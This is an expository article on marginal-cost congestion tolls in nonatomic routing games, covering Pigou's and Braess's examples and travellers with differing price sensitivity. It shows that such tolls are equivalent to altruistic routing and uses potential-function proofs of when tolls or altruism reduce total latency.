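# Marginal-cost tolls when travellers differ in price sensitivity, and their equivalence to altruistic routing

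## The routing model and why a marginal-cost toll works when everyone is alike

A marginal-cost toll charges each traveller on a road for the delay they add for everyone else on it. If all travellers trade time against money at the same known rate, the toll produces the traffic pattern with the least total travel time on networks of any shape. Economists proved this in the 1950s, and *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) still calls the toll "the standard remedy" for congestion.

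Actual travellers value time differently. A surgeon late for an operation and a pensioner on the way to the shops will not pay the same amount to save ten minutes, so the same toll affects their choices differently. It is harder to determine whether the toll still restores the best traffic pattern for such a population. Part of the answer is that a driver who pays a marginal-cost toll can weigh routes in exactly the same way as a driver who pays nothing but cares, to some degree, about the delay of others.

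### Origins

The idea is usually named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) briefly discusses two roads joining the same two places. Pigou wrote that drivers left to themselves spread out until driving is equally troublesome on both roads. But moving a few carts off the congested road might save the remaining drivers a lot of trouble and add very little elsewhere, so a well-chosen tax on that road could help.

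According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou used the road example to illustrate a mistaken claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much, not to argue for congestion tolls. The economist Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient toll without any tax, and Pigou dropped the passage from the second edition. A. A. Walters revived the example in 1954 for public roads, which have no private owner.

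In *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) developed the general theory, extending the analysis from two roads to a whole network with many origins and destinations. They proposed "efficiency tolls", under which everyone would pay "a toll equal to his contribution to the total cost of others". Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten’s Studies*, found eight favourable reviews of the book, but no reviewer recognised the significance of its network model.

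### The model

A nonatomic routing game is a model of traffic in which a continuum of travellers, each too small to affect delays alone, choose routes through a network. Every traveller has an origin and a destination, and a route is a chain of roads from one to the other. The flow on a road, f, is the amount of traffic using it, while "a flow" on its own means the whole traffic pattern. Each road has a latency function ℓ(f), which gives the travel time at flow f and never decreases as f grows. Much of the theory deals with affine latency functions, ℓ(f) = af + b, where b is the travel time on the empty road and a is the extra time per unit of traffic.

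Total latency is the travel time of all travellers added together. A road with flow f and travel time ℓ(f) contributes f·ℓ(f), so

L = Σ f·ℓ(f), summed over all roads.

The optimal flow is the traffic pattern that minimizes L. A Nash flow is a pattern in which no traveller can lower their own cost by changing route. Without tolls, the cost is travel time, so all the routes in use between a given origin and destination take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. J. G. Wardrop stated this condition in 1952, which is why transport researchers call a Nash flow a Wardrop equilibrium. Beckmann and colleagues proved that with continuous latency functions such a flow always exists, and that if there are several, they all have the same total latency.

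That last fact makes it possible to measure how much selfish routing increases total latency. The price of anarchy is the worst ratio, over a class of networks and populations, of total latency in a Nash flow to total latency in the optimal flow. A price of anarchy of 1 means that selfish routing never raises total latency above the optimum in that class.

### Pigou's two roads

The modern version of Pigou's example has one unit of traffic and two roads. The narrow road has latency ℓ(f) = f, so it takes no time when empty and one unit of time when everybody uses it. The wide road always takes one unit of time.

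Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road, because it is quicker as long as any traffic remains on the wide one. Total latency is then 1 × 1 = 1.

If instead a planner sends a fraction f of travellers on the narrow road and 1 − f on the wide one, total latency is f² + (1 − f). This is smallest at f = 1/2, where the derivative 2f − 1 is zero and total latency is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The half on the wide road take 1, as everyone does in the Nash flow, and the half on the narrow road take 1/2. This split needs enforcement, because anyone on the wide road could halve their travel time by switching.

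The ratio of the two totals is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that no network with affine latency functions has a higher ratio, whatever its size or structure. Steeper latency functions can produce higher ratios. If the narrow road has latency f¹⁰, everyone still takes it, for a total of 1, while the optimal flow puts about 79 per cent of the traffic there, for a total of about 0.28. As the exponent grows, the optimal total approaches zero, so the price of anarchy over all latency functions is infinite.

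### Deriving the toll

The trouble on the narrow road is that a traveller who joins it looks only at their own travel time. The effect on total latency is larger. A road contributes f·ℓ(f) to the total, and the derivative of that product is

ℓ(f) + f·ℓ'(f).

The term ℓ(f) is the newcomer's own travel time. The term f·ℓ'(f) is the slowdown per unit of added traffic, ℓ'(f), multiplied by the amount of traffic slowed. Selfish travellers consider ℓ(f) and ignore f·ℓ'(f). The marginal-cost toll is f·ℓ'(f), so a traveller who counts one unit of toll as one unit of time faces the full derivative, ℓ(f) + f·ℓ'(f).

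On Pigou's narrow road, ℓ'(f) = 1, so the toll is f. The wide road has a constant travel time, so its toll is zero. A traveller now compares a cost of 2f on the narrow road (travel time f plus toll f) with 1 on the wide road. The two are equal at f = 1/2, which is the optimal flow. Knight's private owner of the narrow road would set the same toll. Because the wide road is free and has a travel time of 1, the owner can charge at most 1 − f, and revenue of f(1 − f) is greatest at f = 1/2, where the toll is 1/2.

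At the tolled Nash flow in this example, travellers on the narrow road spend 1/2 in time and 1/2 in toll, and travellers on the wide road spend 1 in time. Everyone therefore bears a total cost of 1, the same as before the toll. The toll raises 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in revenue, which equals the saving in total latency, so travellers are better off only if the revenue is returned to them. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) makes this assumption explicit, stating that counting only travel time is appropriate when the authority can return the money, for instance as an equal refund to everyone. Whether total latency is the right objective becomes an open question once travellers value time differently.

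The toll f·ℓ'(f) varies with the flow. An authority could instead charge a fixed toll, equal to f·ℓ'(f) at the optimal flow, but it would then need to know how much traffic to expect. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, give the case of a planner on Pigou's roads who expects a quarter of a unit of traffic and so fixes the toll at 1/4. If a full unit arrives, three quarters of it takes the narrow road and total latency is 13/16, above the optimal 12/16. A toll that varies with the flow adjusts to the actual traffic. It is also locally computed, meaning that the authority can set it from a road's own latency function alone, without knowing the network or the demand. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, call such tolls "network-agnostic".

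### Why it works on any network

The toll works on general networks, not only on two parallel roads. The marginal cost of a road with flow f is m(f) = ℓ(f) + f·ℓ'(f). We assume for now that every traveller counts one unit of toll as one unit of time, so the cost of a route under the toll is the sum of m over its roads. A tolled Nash flow is therefore a flow in which every route in use has the smallest sum of m among all routes for the same trip.

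The optimal flow also has this property. If a route in use had a larger sum of m than another route for the same trip, moving a small amount of traffic to the other route would reduce total latency, so the flow would not be optimal.

The converse needs one more assumption. A flow might have the property and still be a poor one, in the way that a walker can stand at the bottom of a small dip while a deep valley lies beyond the ridge. What excludes this is convexity of f·ℓ(f) on every road: the road's contribution to total latency must grow at a rate that never slackens. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so for any two flow values f and g on a road,

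g·ℓ(g) ≥ f·ℓ(f) + m(f)·(g − f).

Let f be the tolled Nash flow and g any other flow that carries the same trips. When the inequality is summed over all roads, its left side is the total latency of g, and its right side is the total latency of f plus the sum of m(f)·(g − f). That sum is the cost of g's routes minus the cost of f's routes, both measured at the tolled costs under f. Travellers in f already use the lowest-cost routes at those costs, so the difference cannot be negative. Hence g has at least as much total latency as f, and f is optimal.

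For f·ℓ(f) to be convex, the latency function must satisfy 2ℓ'(f) + f·ℓ''(f) ≥ 0. Every convex latency function does, including affine functions and polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. A road whose delay rises steeply and then abruptly levels off can violate this condition, and the toll may then keep traffic in a suboptimal pattern.

Braess's paradox, a puzzle about road building, is a good test. Two routes lead from an origin to a destination. One has a narrow stretch whose latency equals its flow f, followed by a wide stretch that always takes 1. The other has the wide stretch first. One unit of traffic splits evenly, and everyone takes 3/2. A new shortcut that takes no time then lets drivers use both narrow stretches in a row. In the new Nash flow, everyone does so and takes 2. The optimal flow is still the even split, with the shortcut empty.

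With marginal-cost tolls, a narrow stretch costs 2f. At the even split that is 1, so the two original routes each cost 1 + 1 = 2, and the route over the shortcut also costs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Nobody gains by moving to the shortcut, and total latency stays at 3/2. The shortcut carries no toll because its travel time does not depend on its flow, so only the tolls on the narrow stretches deter travellers from using it.

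The theorem depends on each traveller being negligibly small. With finitely many players who are not negligibly small, the optimal flow is still an equilibrium under the toll, but worse equilibria can also exist. In the polynomial games that *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) covers, the price of anarchy is higher with marginal-cost tolls than with no toll. On a fixed network the problem shrinks as the number of players grows, so treating travellers as a continuum is a fair approximation for commuters in private cars, though it may not be for a few large delivery fleets.

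### Price sensitivity

So far the toll has been measured in time, but real tolls are charged in money. Price sensitivity, written s, converts between the two. It is the number of minutes of delay that a traveller treats as equal to one unit of toll, and is the reciprocal of the value of time, which transport planners use routinely. The US Department of Transportation's first guidance on the value of time, in 1997, set it as a percentage of hourly income that depended on the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. In a comparison for 2026, the California transport department, Caltrans, lists federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for intercity travel.

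A local traveller who values time at $21.80 an hour treats one dollar as equal to 60/21.80, or about 2.75, minutes, so s is about 2.75. For the intercity traveller, s is about 2.13. A $4 toll is equivalent to about 11 minutes of delay for the local traveller and 8.5 minutes for the intercity traveller. People who value their time highly have a low s, so tolls influence their choices less.

On a road with toll τ(f), the traveller's cost is

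ℓ(f) + s·τ(f),

and the cost of a route is the sum over its roads. A population is uniform if all travellers share the same s.

The theorem above assumed s = 1. Suppose instead that everyone has s = 2.75, with travel time in minutes and tolls in dollars. A toll of f·ℓ'(f) dollars would then weigh 2.75 times as much as it should. To correct this, we multiply every toll by a common factor κ, the toll scale. Travellers now face ℓ(f) + κs·f·ℓ'(f), which equals the marginal cost m(f) when κ = 1/s, so the same proof holds. The toll scale converts minutes into dollars. A driver who delays the others by a total of ten minutes should pay the equivalent in money, here $3.64.

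An authority that gets the exchange rate wrong misses the optimum. On Pigou's roads, with times and tolls back in that example's own units, the narrow road costs f(1 + κs), so its flow settles at 1/(1 + κs):

| κs | Flow on the narrow road | Total latency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no toll) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.84 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.84 |

Charging double the optimal toll here raises total travel time by exactly as much as charging half of it, and the increase is less than 4 per cent of the optimal total. Behaviour depends only on the product κs, so doubling the toll has the same effect as doubling everyone's sensitivity.

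### Travellers who are not alike

A marginal-cost toll can still work when travellers differ in some ways. In one example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, people differ in how much they value the trip, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they may stay at home. There is only one road, and its latency is f, the fraction of people who travel. Without a toll, half of them travel. The marginal-cost toll doubles the perceived cost to 2f, so only the third who value the trip most travel, which is the socially best outcome. Everyone in this example weighs delay against money in the same way, so the toll adds the intended amount to each person's perceived cost.

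If travellers differ in s, however, no single toll scale can equal 1/s for all of them. The authority could charge each type of traveller a different toll on the same road, as in schemes economists have studied. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2002), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, object that the collector would have to know each user's type as they drive past, and look for a single toll per road instead.

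Pigou's two roads show how much the outcome depends on the mix of sensitivities. Suppose the toll on the narrow road is still f, and some travellers have s = 1/2 while the others have s = 2. If the two groups are equally large, the less sensitive half takes the narrow road and the more sensitive half takes the wide one. This flow is optimal, although no traveller faces the correct marginal cost. With the same roads and toll, but three quarters of the population at s = 1/2, the flow on the narrow road rises to 2/3 and total latency is 0.78. The authority will seldom know which population it has. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) models this by assuming that the authority knows at most a lower and an upper bound on the sensitivities.

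Beckmann and colleagues had already written a few pages on two tolled roads whose users value time differently. Their theorem does not apply to a general network with one toll per road and a population whose sensitivities the authority does not know. It therefore leaves open how far the resulting Nash flow can be from the optimal flow, and whether that flow can be worse than the one with no toll.

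## When a tolled traveller and an altruistic traveller have the same costs

Much of what researchers know about tolls on drivers who differ in price sensitivity comes from studies of drivers who care about the delay they cause others. A tolled driver and a partly altruistic one can rank routes in the same order, so theorems about altruistic drivers also apply to tolled drivers if a few conditions hold.

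### The altruist's cost

In a 1997 survey of experiments on public goods, the economist John Ledyard suggested describing a partly altruistic person as someone who minimizes a mixture of their own cost and the cost to everyone. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, turned this into a general model. Each player has an altruism level α between 0 and 1 and a perceived cost of

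(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost.

A player with α = 0 is selfish, while a player with α = 1 minimizes the total cost, including their own. A fully altruistic player therefore gives their own minutes the same weight as anyone else's.

The formula must be changed for a continuum of travellers, because a single driver's choice of route then has no effect on total latency. The second term would be the same for every route, so a partly altruistic driver would choose as a selfish one does, and a fully altruistic driver would have no reason to prefer any route.

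Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, let the driver weigh the increase in latency they cause for others. Chen and colleagues justify this by taking a limit of finite games. Suppose N drivers make up one unit of traffic, so that each has size δ = 1/N. A driver who joins a road and brings its flow up to f raises the road's contribution to total latency from (f − δ)·ℓ(f − δ) to f·ℓ(f). The increase shrinks to nothing as N grows, but so does the driver's own share of total latency, δ·ℓ(f). What matters is the increase per unit of traffic,

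[f·ℓ(f) − (f − δ)·ℓ(f − δ)] / δ,

which tends to the derivative of f·ℓ(f), the marginal cost ℓ + f·ℓ'. On Pigou's narrow road at f = 1/2, the expression equals 0.99 with a hundred drivers, 0.999 with a thousand, and 1 in the limit.

In *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2021) describes an altruist who considers what would happen if a small but representative share of the population made the same switch. Chen and colleagues contrast people who say that their own drive to work makes no difference to pollution with people who ask, "What would happen if everyone acted the way I do?" That question is looser than the model, in which only a small share of the population moves. If everyone moved to an empty road, it would fill up. Toll payers don't need this thought experiment, because they are charged f·ℓ' however small a part of the traffic they are.

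### The identity

On a road with flow f and latency ℓ, the altruist's cost is

(1 − α)·ℓ + α·(ℓ + f·ℓ')

= ℓ − α·ℓ + α·ℓ + α·f·ℓ'

= ℓ + α·f·ℓ'.

A traveller with price sensitivity s who pays a marginal-cost toll at toll scale κ has, as before, the cost

ℓ + κs·f·ℓ'.

The two costs agree on every road and at every flow when

α = κs.

The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads, so the two travellers also have the same cost on every route. Whether a traffic pattern is a Nash flow depends only on how each traveller compares routes at that flow. If we replace every tolled traveller with an untolled one with α = κs, the Nash flows therefore stay the same. Total latency depends only on the flows on the roads, and the optimal flow depends on neither s nor α, so the price of anarchy and the perversity index are also the same for both populations.

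The federal value of time is $21.80 an hour for local travellers and $28.20 for intercity travellers. If an authority charges about 36 cents per minute of delay caused, which is the right rate for local travellers, then local travellers have α = 1 and intercity travellers have α = 21.80/28.20, or about 0.77. The toll makes intercity travellers behave like people who give others' minutes about three quarters of the weight they give their own.

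Raising the toll scale κ raises every traveller's effective altruism α in proportion. If one traveller is four times as price-sensitive as another, the first has four times the effective altruism at every toll scale. Tolls also add to any altruism a traveller already has. A driver with altruism level 0.3 who pays a toll with κs = 1 has the cost ℓ + 1.3·f·ℓ', so a toll calibrated for selfish drivers deters this driver too strongly.

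Researchers in both fields use the identity. Chen and colleagues note that their results can be read as statements about players "with different tradeoffs between taxes and delay" who pay tolls based on marginal cost. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calls the toll's effect "an artificial altruism" and notes that results on harm from altruists apply directly to imperfect tolls. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, use the same cost, with α = 1 for altruists and α = 0 for the rest. One of the toll results in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* also follows from a theorem that Chen and colleagues proved about altruists.

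Papers define the altruism coefficient differently, so a value from one may need converting before it is used in another. Chen and Kempe write β for what is α here, and Milchtaich writes r. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) give weight 1 − ξ to a traveller's own cost and ξ to the cost of the other travellers. Dividing by 1 − ξ gives α = ξ/(1 − ξ), so full altruism (α = 1) corresponds to ξ = 1/2, and α = 1/2 corresponds to ξ = 1/3.

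### What the identity requires

The equivalence requires a toll that varies with traffic, because the altruist's extra term, α·f·ℓ', does too. A fixed toll can match that term at only one flow, so tolled and altruistic travellers can route differently even when demand is exactly what the planner expected. Suppose Pigou's roads carry one unit of traffic, as expected, and the toll on the narrow road is fixed at 1/2, the correct value at the optimal flow. If everyone has s = 1, the flow on the narrow road is 1/2, just as with a varying toll. If everyone has s = 1/2, the narrow road costs f + 1/4 and the wide one 1, so the flow on the narrow road settles at 3/4 and total latency is about 0.81. For a population with α = 1/2, the narrow road costs 1.5f, so its flow settles at 2/3 and total latency is about 0.78.

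The tolled cost assumes that money and time add linearly, so a toll twice as large weighs twice as much, whatever else the traveller pays. Suppose instead that large tolls bother a traveller disproportionately, so that a total toll of t feels like t² units of time. One road with a toll of 1 then adds 1 to the perceived cost, and two such roads add 4. An altruist with α = 1 would perceive 1 and 2. No single α fits both trips, because the perceived cost of a road depends on which other roads are on the route. A daily cap on charges, set by the authority, causes a similar problem. Once drivers reach the cap, they pay no further tolls and choose routes like selfish drivers for the rest of the day.

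The mix of price sensitivities has to match the mix of altruism levels for each type of trip, not just overall. For example, two towns might each have a pair of Pigou roads and one unit of traffic, with half of all the drivers at α = 1 and the other half at α = 0. If the altruists all live in one town, that town has the optimal total cost of 3/4 and the other has a cost of 1, for a sum of 7/4. If each town has half of each, the selfish drivers take the narrow road, the altruists take the wide one, and both towns reach 3/4, for a sum of 3/2. The model of Chen and colleagues accordingly has a separate distribution of altruism for each type of trip. Brown's model also lets altruistic and selfish drivers have different sets of routes open to them, so a translation into tolls has to give sensitive travellers the altruists' routes and insensitive travellers the selfish drivers' routes.

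The algebra works for any value of κs, but its meaning changes outside the range from 0 to 1. If κs is above 1, the traveller acts as if they weigh others' delay above their own. Few people are like that, and many theorems on altruism do not cover this case. Chen and colleagues limit α to the range from 0 to 1, and Milchtaich also stops at 1. To apply such a theorem to a toll, the authority has to keep κ at or below 1/s, where s is the sensitivity of the most sensitive traveller. If the sensitivities are 1/2 and 2, κ can be at most 1/2, so α for the less sensitive group is at most 1/4.

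A negative α represents spite, the wish to slow others down, and corresponds to a subsidy for causing delay. For example, suppose drivers choose between a road with latency f and one that always takes 1/2. Selfish drivers split evenly, for a total latency of 1/2. With α = −1/2, the congestible road has a perceived cost of f/2, so everyone takes it and the total latency is 1. An authority would also double the total latency if it paid drivers with s = 1 for half of the delay they cause. Chen and Kempe extend some of their bounds to spiteful drivers, but Chen and colleagues warn that many results fail for negative α.

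### The same choices, but not the same motives or welfare

On Pigou's two roads, fully altruistic drivers split evenly, as do tolled drivers with κs = 1. The altruists pay no tolls, so those on the wide road are not compensated for travelling twice as long as those on the narrow road. When drivers are tolled, the toll on the narrow road offsets its shorter travel time, so every driver bears the same cost.

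Total latency is also a more natural objective for altruists, who in this model care about other people's travel time, than for toll payers who value a minute at different amounts of money.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the linear formula simplifies human motives. In its support, they point to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, under which an animal should help a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to itself. This rule has the same form, with relatedness in place of α. But behavioural economists also study people who are generous only towards those they believe to be generous, or who respond to kindness with kindness and to hostility with hostility. A driver like this has no fixed α, because the weight given to other people depends on what the driver believes about them. A marginal-cost toll doesn't depend on those beliefs, so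 it would not imitate this driver.

### Adding a toll on travel time itself

The identity extends to a larger family of tolls, which *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* studies. The authority charges

κ₁·ℓ + κ₂·f·ℓ'

on each road, so that part of the toll is proportional to the travel time and part to the delay imposed on others. The traveller's cost becomes

ℓ + s·(κ₁·ℓ + κ₂·f·ℓ') = (1 + sκ₁)·ℓ + sκ₂·f·ℓ'.

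Dividing a traveller's costs on all roads by the same positive number does not change which route is cheapest. We can therefore divide by 1 + sκ₁ and get ℓ + α·f·ℓ', with

α = sκ₂/(1 + sκ₁).

When κ₁ = 0, this reduces to the earlier identity. When κ₂ = 0, α = 0 for everyone, because a toll proportional to travel time raises each traveller's cost by the same proportion on every route, so nobody changes route.

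The division requires 1 + sκ₁ to be positive. This always holds when κ₁ is positive, but κ₁ can also be negative, which means the authority pays drivers for time spent on the road. The payment must stay below what that time is worth to the most sensitive traveller, so κ₁ must exceed −1/s for that person. If κ₁ is lower, that traveller is better off the longer the trip takes, and their ranking of routes reverses.

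Keeping everybody's α at or below 1 requires sκ₂ ≤ 1 + sκ₁, or κ₂ ≤ κ₁ + 1/s. This too is tightest for the most sensitive traveller. For a population with sensitivities of 1/2 and 2, the limit is κ₂ = κ₁ + 1/2, and tolls at the limit give these altruism levels:

| κ₁ | κ₂ | α if s = 1/2 | α if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 1/4 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 21/2 | 0.875 | 1 |

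The extra term changes the ratio between the two groups, which the toll scale alone could not do. As κ₁ grows, the sensitivity s matters less, and large enough tolls make everyone nearly fully altruistic. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that even a road that never slows down carries a toll of ten times its travel time.

### Altruists as a fleet under one controller

Under tolls, a population with only α = 0 and α = 1 consists of drivers who ignore the charge, perhaps because an employer pays it, and drivers for whom κs = 1. The second group can also be seen as a fleet whose routes a single controller sets to reduce total latency, while the remaining drivers respond selfishly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and the others adapt.

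Chen and colleagues point out that a controller can reproduce any Nash flow of the mixed population by sending each of its vehicles where the altruist would have gone. The selfish drivers then see the same traffic on every road, so they have no reason to switch routes.

If altruists guarantee a certain total latency, some strategy for the controller achieves it too, so altruists cannot guarantee a total that no controller strategy can. Chen and colleagues combine this second inference with a 2007 theorem on controlled fleets by Bonifaci and colleagues to show that the price of anarchy on general networks is unbounded for mixed populations, even when the average altruism level is arbitrarily close to 1.

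They left the converse open, saying they did not know whether every strategy of the controller corresponds to a Nash flow with the same total latency. Taken literally, the converse is false. On Pigou's roads, a foolish controller in charge of half the traffic could send it all down the narrow road. The selfish half would follow, for a total latency of 1, whereas the same number of altruists would take the wide road, for a total of 3/4. A good controller can always copy the routes that the fleet's drivers would choose if they were selfish, and so never needs to make traffic worse than it would be if everyone were selfish. Altruists lack this option, because they follow their own marginal costs even on networks where doing so makes traffic worse.

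### Whether a Nash flow exists

All of this matters only if a mixed population has a Nash flow, and with finitely many drivers it may have none. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, describe two identical roads on which each driver takes 4, 8, 9 or 11 minutes when the road carries one, two, three or four drivers, respectively. Three of the drivers are selfish and one is a full altruist. If they split two and two, everyone takes 8 minutes and the total is 32. The altruist then moves to the other road, because three drivers at 9 minutes and one at 4 make a total of 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road can now cut 9 minutes to 8 by joining the lone driver, which restores the two-and-two split. The other arrangements are also unstable, so there is no Nash flow.

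The trouble comes from the unusual delays, in which the third driver on a road adds only one minute to the others' trips. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that a stable state always exists if delays are affine, on any network and for any mix of altruism levels. With quadratic delays, a stable state may not exist even when all drivers have the same origin and destination. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

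Chen and Kempe proved that, with a continuum of travellers, a Nash flow exists for any mix of altruism levels, even infinitely many different ones. Their proof uses a 1984 theorem by the economist Andreu Mas-Colell about games with infinitely many players, which requires only that each player's payoff change continuously with what the rest of the population does. Here the payoff is minus the cost ℓ + α·f·ℓ', which is continuous if ℓ and ℓ' are. Substituting α = κs shows that a Nash flow also exists for tolled travellers with any mix of sensitivities.

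Mas-Colell's proof shows that an equilibrium exists but does not construct one. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no algorithm for finding a Nash flow even with two altruism levels. Lacking such an algorithm makes it harder for an authority to predict the effect of a toll.

### Slowdown information

A partial remedy came from a study of a quite different instrument. Brown (2022), in *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing*, considers a traffic service that tells drivers how much slower each route is than it would be if empty. Some drivers dislike slowdowns as such, beyond the time they lose. Each driver has a slowdown sensitivity β between 0 and 1, and the planner chooses a signal strength γ, where 0 means no information and 1 means the accurate figure. The driver's cost on a road is

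(1 − γβ)·ℓ(f) + γβ·(ℓ(f) − ℓ(0)) = ℓ(f) − γβ·ℓ(0).

This kind of driver gives less weight to the time a road would take when empty, and so tends to prefer long, uncongested roads.

Suppose that every road has a latency of the form ℓ(f) = a·f^d + b, with the same exponent d throughout the network. The marginal-cost toll is then f·ℓ' = d·a·f^d, which is d times the slowdown a·f^d. Making drivers averse to slowdowns should therefore resemble charging them the toll, and the algebra confirms it. The driver's cost is a·f^d + (1 − γβ)·b. Dividing by 1 − γβ gives

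a·f^d/(1 − γβ) + b,

while an altruist's cost is (1 + dα)·a·f^d + b. The two agree when

α = γβ/(d(1 − γβ)).

With affine latencies (d = 1), a driver with γβ = 1/2 behaves as a full altruist. On Pigou's roads, this driver's cost is f on the narrow road and 1/2 on the wide one, so a population of such drivers splits evenly, which is optimal. With d = 4, the same driver has α = 1/4, and full altruism requires γβ = 4/5.

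Brown uses this translation to derive results about slowdown signals from the literature on tolls and altruism. On parallel networks, a signal strength of up to d/(d + 1), which keeps α at or below 1 for all drivers, never increases total latency, but on general networks a signal of any strength can increase it.

The best signal may also be untruthful. Brown shows this for a planner who knows only the lowest and highest values of β in the population, on parallel networks with affine latencies where every road carries traffic even without a signal. The signal γ with the best worst-case performance is one divided by the sum of those two values. If β ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, γ is 1.25, so the planner should exaggerate every slowdown by a quarter. Total latency is then at most about 8 per cent above the optimum. The model leaves out the possibility that drivers notice the exaggeration and stop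 trusting the signal.

For tolls, the useful by-product is a method of computation. In the slowdown version of the cost, a·f^d + (1 − γβ)·b, the part that depends on traffic is the same for everyone, and the part that differs between drivers does not depend on traffic. Games of this kind have a potential function, a single function of the whole traffic pattern whose minima are the Nash flows. In terms of altruism levels, it is

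Φ = Σ [ a·f^(d+1)/(d + 1) + b·Σᵢ fᵢ/(1 + dαᵢ) ],

where the outer sum runs over roads and fᵢ is the part of a road's flow that consists of travellers with altruism level αᵢ. Moving a little traffic of type i onto a road changes Φ at the rate a·f^d + b/(1 + dαᵢ), which is that traveller's own cost divided by 1 + dαᵢ. At the minimum no such move lowers Φ, so nobody has a cheaper route. Because Φ is convex, a computer can find the minimum by moving downhill step by step. Brown calls the original game a weighted potential game, since each traveller's cost matches the change in Φ only up to a personal factor.

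In an example on Pigou's roads, three quarters of the drivers have α = 1/4 and the rest have α = 1, as a toll scale of 1/2 would produce from sensitivities of 1/2 and 2. When everyone is on the narrow road, moving traffic off it lowers Φ at a rate of f = 1. Adding traffic to the wide road raises Φ at a rate of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the full altruists and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for the others, so the full altruists move first. Once they are all on the wide road, f is 3/4, which is less than 0.8, and moving anyone else would raise Φ. The Nash flow therefore has three quarters of the traffic on the narrow road and a total latency of about 0.81.

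The method requires every road to have the same exponent d. If one road has d = 1 and another has d = 4, we must divide the altruist's cost by 1 + α on the first and by 1 + 4α on the second, and dividing by different numbers can change which route has the lowest cost. Mas-Colell's theorem still guarantees a Nash flow here, but we cannot find it with this potential function.

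## What potential functions prove when everyone has the same sensitivity

If all travellers share one altruism level, or one price sensitivity, a potential function exists even when the exponents in the latency functions differ from road to road. This function gives short proofs that a marginal-cost toll below the correct level never makes traffic worse than no toll, and that total latency under such a toll is within a known factor of the optimum.

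### The potential of a uniform population

For selfish drivers, we can picture each road's latency function as a curve over the flow. The road's potential is the area under that curve from zero to the current flow, and the potential of a traffic pattern is the sum over roads:

Φ₀ = Σ ∫₀^f ℓ(t) dt.

Drivers who switch to a quicker route lower Φ₀, and Φ₀ is convex because latency never decreases with flow. The Nash flows are therefore exactly the flows that minimise Φ₀, as with the potential for slowdown-averse drivers.

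No driver tries to minimize Φ₀, and it differs from total latency, L. A road contributes f·ℓ(f) to L, which is the area of a rectangle of width f and height ℓ(f), while Φ₀ includes only the part of that rectangle below the latency curve. On Pigou's roads, with flow f on the narrow one, Φ₀ = f²/2 + (1 − f) and L = f² + (1 − f). Φ₀ is smallest at f = 1, while L is smallest at f = 1/2.

Full altruists respond to the marginal cost ℓ + f·ℓ'. The area under that curve is f·ℓ(f), so their potential is total latency itself. A driver with altruism level α has the cost (1 − α)·ℓ + α·(ℓ + f·ℓ'), a weighted average of the two curves, and the areas average in the same way:

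Φ_α = (1 − α)·Φ₀ + α·L.

On Pigou's roads, the potential function is (1 + α)·f²/2 + (1 − f), which is smallest at f = 1/(1 + α). The toll produced the same flow, with κs in place of α.

### Why more altruism never raises total latency

A uniform population behaves as if it chose a traffic pattern by weighing L against Φ₀. A higher α gives L more weight, so it will not lead to a pattern with a higher L. Similarly, someone who chooses a flat by weighing the rent against the distance to work will not end up in a more expensive flat if they start to give the rent more weight.

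Milchtaich turns this into a proof. Take two altruism levels α₁ < α₂ ≤ 1, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ and Nash flows x and y. From the definition of the potential,

(1 − α₁)·Φ₂ − (1 − α₂)·Φ₁ = (α₂ − α₁)·L,

because the Φ₀ terms cancel. Subtracting this equation at y from the same equation at x gives

(α₂ − α₁)·[L(x) − L(y)] = (1 − α₁)·[Φ₂(x) − Φ₂(y)] + (1 − α₂)·[Φ₁(y) − Φ₁(x)].

The flow y minimizes Φ₂ and the flow x minimizes Φ₁, so neither bracket on the right is negative. Hence L(x) ≥ L(y), so total latency is no higher in the more altruistic population. The proof does not depend on the layout of the network or the number of origins and destinations.

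The proof requires every Nash flow to be a global minimum of the potential, which depends on the shape of the latency functions. Milchtaich assumes that latency and marginal cost both increase strictly with flow. Each altruism level then has only one Nash flow, and total latency falls strictly whenever a rise in α changes that flow. If f·ℓ(f) is merely convex, as in the proof that the correct toll is optimal, total latency still cannot rise with α. Without convexity, traffic could settle at a local minimum of the potential that is not global, and the proof would not apply.

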